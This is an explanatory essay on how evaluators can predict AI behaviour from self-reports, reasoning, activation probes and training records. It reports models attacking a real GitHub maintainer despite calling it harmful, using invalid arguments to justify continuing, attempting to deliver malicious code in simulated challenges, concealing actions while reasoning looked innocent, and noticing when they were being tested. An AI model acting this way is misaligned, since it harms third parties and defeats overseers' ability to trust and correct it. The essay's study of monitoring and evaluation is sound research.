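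An evaluator who asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was harmful, and assumed it would act accordingly, would have wrongly predicted that it would not attack. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked when they said this would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers just asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Mythos 5 was also an extreme case. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

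The study shows that we can't infer a model's behaviour from its answer to a moral question. Even an ideal expected-utility maximiser could answer correctly that an attack would harm someone and then carry it out, if it gave little weight to the harm. The study doesn't show that Mythos 5 would have mispredicted its own behaviour, because the questions were about harm and the limits of the exercise, not about what the model would do next.

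Järviniemi and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task. For instance, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The models often attacked without considering real-world harm, which they mentioned in only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. Asking a model directly can therefore produce a judgement that it doesn't make while working.

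### Directions inside a network

What a model writes can mislead, so we might look at its internal workings. Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. In OLMo-3-7B-Think, each list has 4,096 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If the points for flattering replies tend to lie on one side of the points for candid ones, the line from the centre of the candid group to the centre of the flattering group gives a direction for flattery.

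Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated the search for such directions. Someone supplies the name of a trait and a short description. A language model then writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, together with questions that might bring it out. The researchers collect the target model's replies and calculate

*v* = (average activations in replies with the trait) − (average activations in replies without it).

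To score new text with activations *h*, they calculate how far *h* lies along this direction, which is (*h* · *v*)/|*v*|. Suppose there are only two activations, averaging (3, 1) in flattering replies and (1, 1) in candid ones. Then *v* is (2, 0), and a new request with activations (2.8, 5) scores 2.8. This is closer to the flattering average of 3 than to the candid average of 1, so we would expect a flattering reply.

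They tested this on two small open models with three traits (evil, flattery and making things up). A score taken at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the reply showed the trait. These correlations came largely from differences between instructions that plainly encouraged the trait and ones that discouraged it, so the scores were less reliable for subtle differences.

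The same directions can help predict the effects of further training. After the researchers trained the models on various datasets, how far a model had moved along a direction correlated strongly with how much it showed the trait (correlations of 0.76 to 0.97). They could also forecast these effects before training by comparing the replies in the training data with the model's own replies to the same questions. If the replies in the data score higher for flattery than the model's own, training on them will probably make it more flattering. In principle, the company could check a new set of travel conversations this way before training the assistant on it.

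OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a direction in GPT-4o that became more active when narrow training had made the model misbehave outside the area it was trained on. Increasing the direction's activity made the model behave worse and reducing it made the model behave better, so the direction at least partly controls the behaviour and doesn't only correlate with it.

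### How much the internal states add

Levy and colleagues cite *Reasoning theater* (Boppana and colleagues, 2026), which found that a trained probe, a small program that reads a model's activations, could identify the model's final answer well before it appeared in the text. An evaluator could use such a probe to learn that the travel assistant was about to book a particular flight, but not what it would do on another run or with a different request.

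Levy and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence on that, because it compares several methods on the same forecasts. Simple measurements of OLMo's final answer did badly. The probability OLMo gave to the answer's tokens scored 0.129 at predicting whether the answer would recur, and its attention to each part of the prompt scored 0.160 at predicting which parts mattered. The small add-on that used OLMo's unaltered activations did better than these measurements, though not as well as the retrained copy, so the activations contain useful information about future runs.

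Internal measurements can reveal what a model's written reasoning omits. The blogger akulakov describes episodes in which early versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview covered up what they had done. Internal features related to concealment and avoiding suspicion were active, while the written reasoning looked innocent. But researchers examined these features during episodes they already knew were bad. To predict bad behaviour from these features, an evaluator would also need to know how often they are active when nothing is wrong.

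This matters most for rare failures. Suppose a probe detects 90% of the bookings in which the assistant is about to pay a stranger, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If ten of next year's 100,000 bookings are of this kind, the probe will flag nine of them and about 1,000 harmless ones. A flag therefore raises the chance of a bad payment from 0.01% to about 0.9%. That might justify having a person check the booking, though most flagged bookings will be fine.

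She also has to know what to look for. Monitoring a direction for flattery won't show her that an assistant favours one airline. To find a direction for that favouritism, she has to think of it first and be able to produce examples with and without it.

### Predicting from training

The evaluator might instead ask what the company trained the assistant to do. If employees' ratings determined its rewards, we would expect it to book trips that employees like, perhaps at the company's expense. This approach works for Google's run. Anyone who knew that the penalty reached the written reasoning could have predicted that the model would stop mentioning its shortcuts, without knowing anything about its utilities.

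The hard part is predicting how far the effects of training will spread, which can be surprisingly far. OpenAI asked GPT-4o for ways to make money quickly, before and after training it to give incorrect advice about car maintenance. Before the training, its suggestions included freelancing and selling valuables. Afterwards, they included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Good behaviour can also spread beyond the situations a model was trained on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' misbehaviour almost to zero in a separate test, where the model itself faced a dilemma in a fictional scenario. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why.

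Training the models on cases that closely resembled the test improved their test scores, but the improvement did not extend to separate audits of behaviour. If we had assumed that training works best when it most resembles the situation we care about, we would have expected too much from these cases.

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey says that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, which show only that some training carries over.

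Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have affected its answers to direct questions more than its behaviour on long, difficult tasks. They couldn't test this because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Even a developer with full records may not know what caused an improvement. In a larger test with 100 simulated security challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs, and Opus 5.5 in none. Better alignment training might explain the drop, but the later models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs.

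Knowing what training rewarded gives the evaluator a reasonable first guess, which she has to test in situations unlike those in training. With enough access, she could train several small models on different versions of the data and see how each behaves. The measurements in *Persona Vectors* could help her choose which versions to try.

### Access and kinds of prediction

These sources of evidence require very different levels of access. An outsider can ask a model questions, but usually can't see its full reasoning, activations or training data. Even the UK institute, which has more access than most, had to accept OpenAI's temporary condition that only OpenAI's own models could process the full reasoning. According to Exame, the institute thought this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

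| Source | What the evaluator needs | What it can help predict |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | A copy of the model, many labelled runs, and one run on the request in question | The chance that the same output will recur |
| Reading the reasoning | The full text of the reasoning | The end result that a run is heading for |
| Self-reports | Permission to ask questions | Simple features of an exact output, and general tendencies |
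| Internal states | The model's activations, and examples with and without a trait | The chance that a reply will show the trait, and how training data will change its frequency |
| Training | Records of the data and rewards, and ideally the means to train other versions | Which kinds of output will become more or less frequent |

None of these sources can firmly rule out an output. The evaluator might find that the assistant's reasoning never mentions strangers' accounts, that it says it would never pay one, that its activations look normal, and that nothing in its training rewarded such payments. Together, these findings should make her more confident that it won't make such a payment than any one of them would, but they add less confidence if they share a cause. For instance, training that penalised talk of such payments could both keep them out of the assistant's reasoning and lead it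 to say it would never make one.

### Finding limits on a system's goals

An evaluator can predict much more about a maximiser if she can rule out some of the goals it might have, even if she doesn't know every utility. She may only need to know that the assistant cares about outsiders, or that it rarely counts a missed meeting as a success.

A model's stated reasons for stopping might help with the first of these. In the 100 simulated challenges, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code, so a count of attacks can't distinguish them. But Järviniemi and colleagues read the reasoning and found that GPT-5.5 had mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, such as trouble setting up an account, while Opus 5.5 had mostly stopped because it considered the attack harmful or outside the task. If these reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 is more likely to attack when the obstacles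 disappear. The evaluator could check this by removing the obstacles and running the challenges again, though Opus 5.5's result would still be hard to interpret because it is more aware of being tested.

Training records can help the evaluator rule out goals that fit the assistant's past choices but that nothing in training would have produced. We saw that an assistant with a reward of 808 points for a missed meeting could make the same bookings as a normal one. If the company only ever rewarded arrivals, she has good reason to dismiss that possibility. She has less reason to dismiss goals that coincided with arrivals in training, such as pleasing the employee or getting a booking confirmed. One agent, for example, learned to value keys as well as the chests they opened.

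An evaluator could in principle use internal measurements to estimate how often an AI counts failures as successes. In the medical example, she could predict the AI's choice of treatment once she assumed that it counted at most 10% of recorded failures as recoveries, but she had no way to justify that figure. For the travel assistant, she might train a probe to detect whether it counts a completed trip as a success, then apply the probe to trips where the employee missed the meeting. If the probe indicated success in fewer than 10% of those trips, she would have the same kind of limit.

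She would still have to show that the probe measures what the assistant's choices depend on, and not just whether the trip sounds successful. To test this, she could alter the activations that the probe reads, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's misaligned direction, while the assistant compares flights. If she makes a missed meeting register as a success and the assistant then accepts riskier connections, the probe has probably found part of its goal. If its bookings don't change, she can't use the 10% as a limit on its goal.
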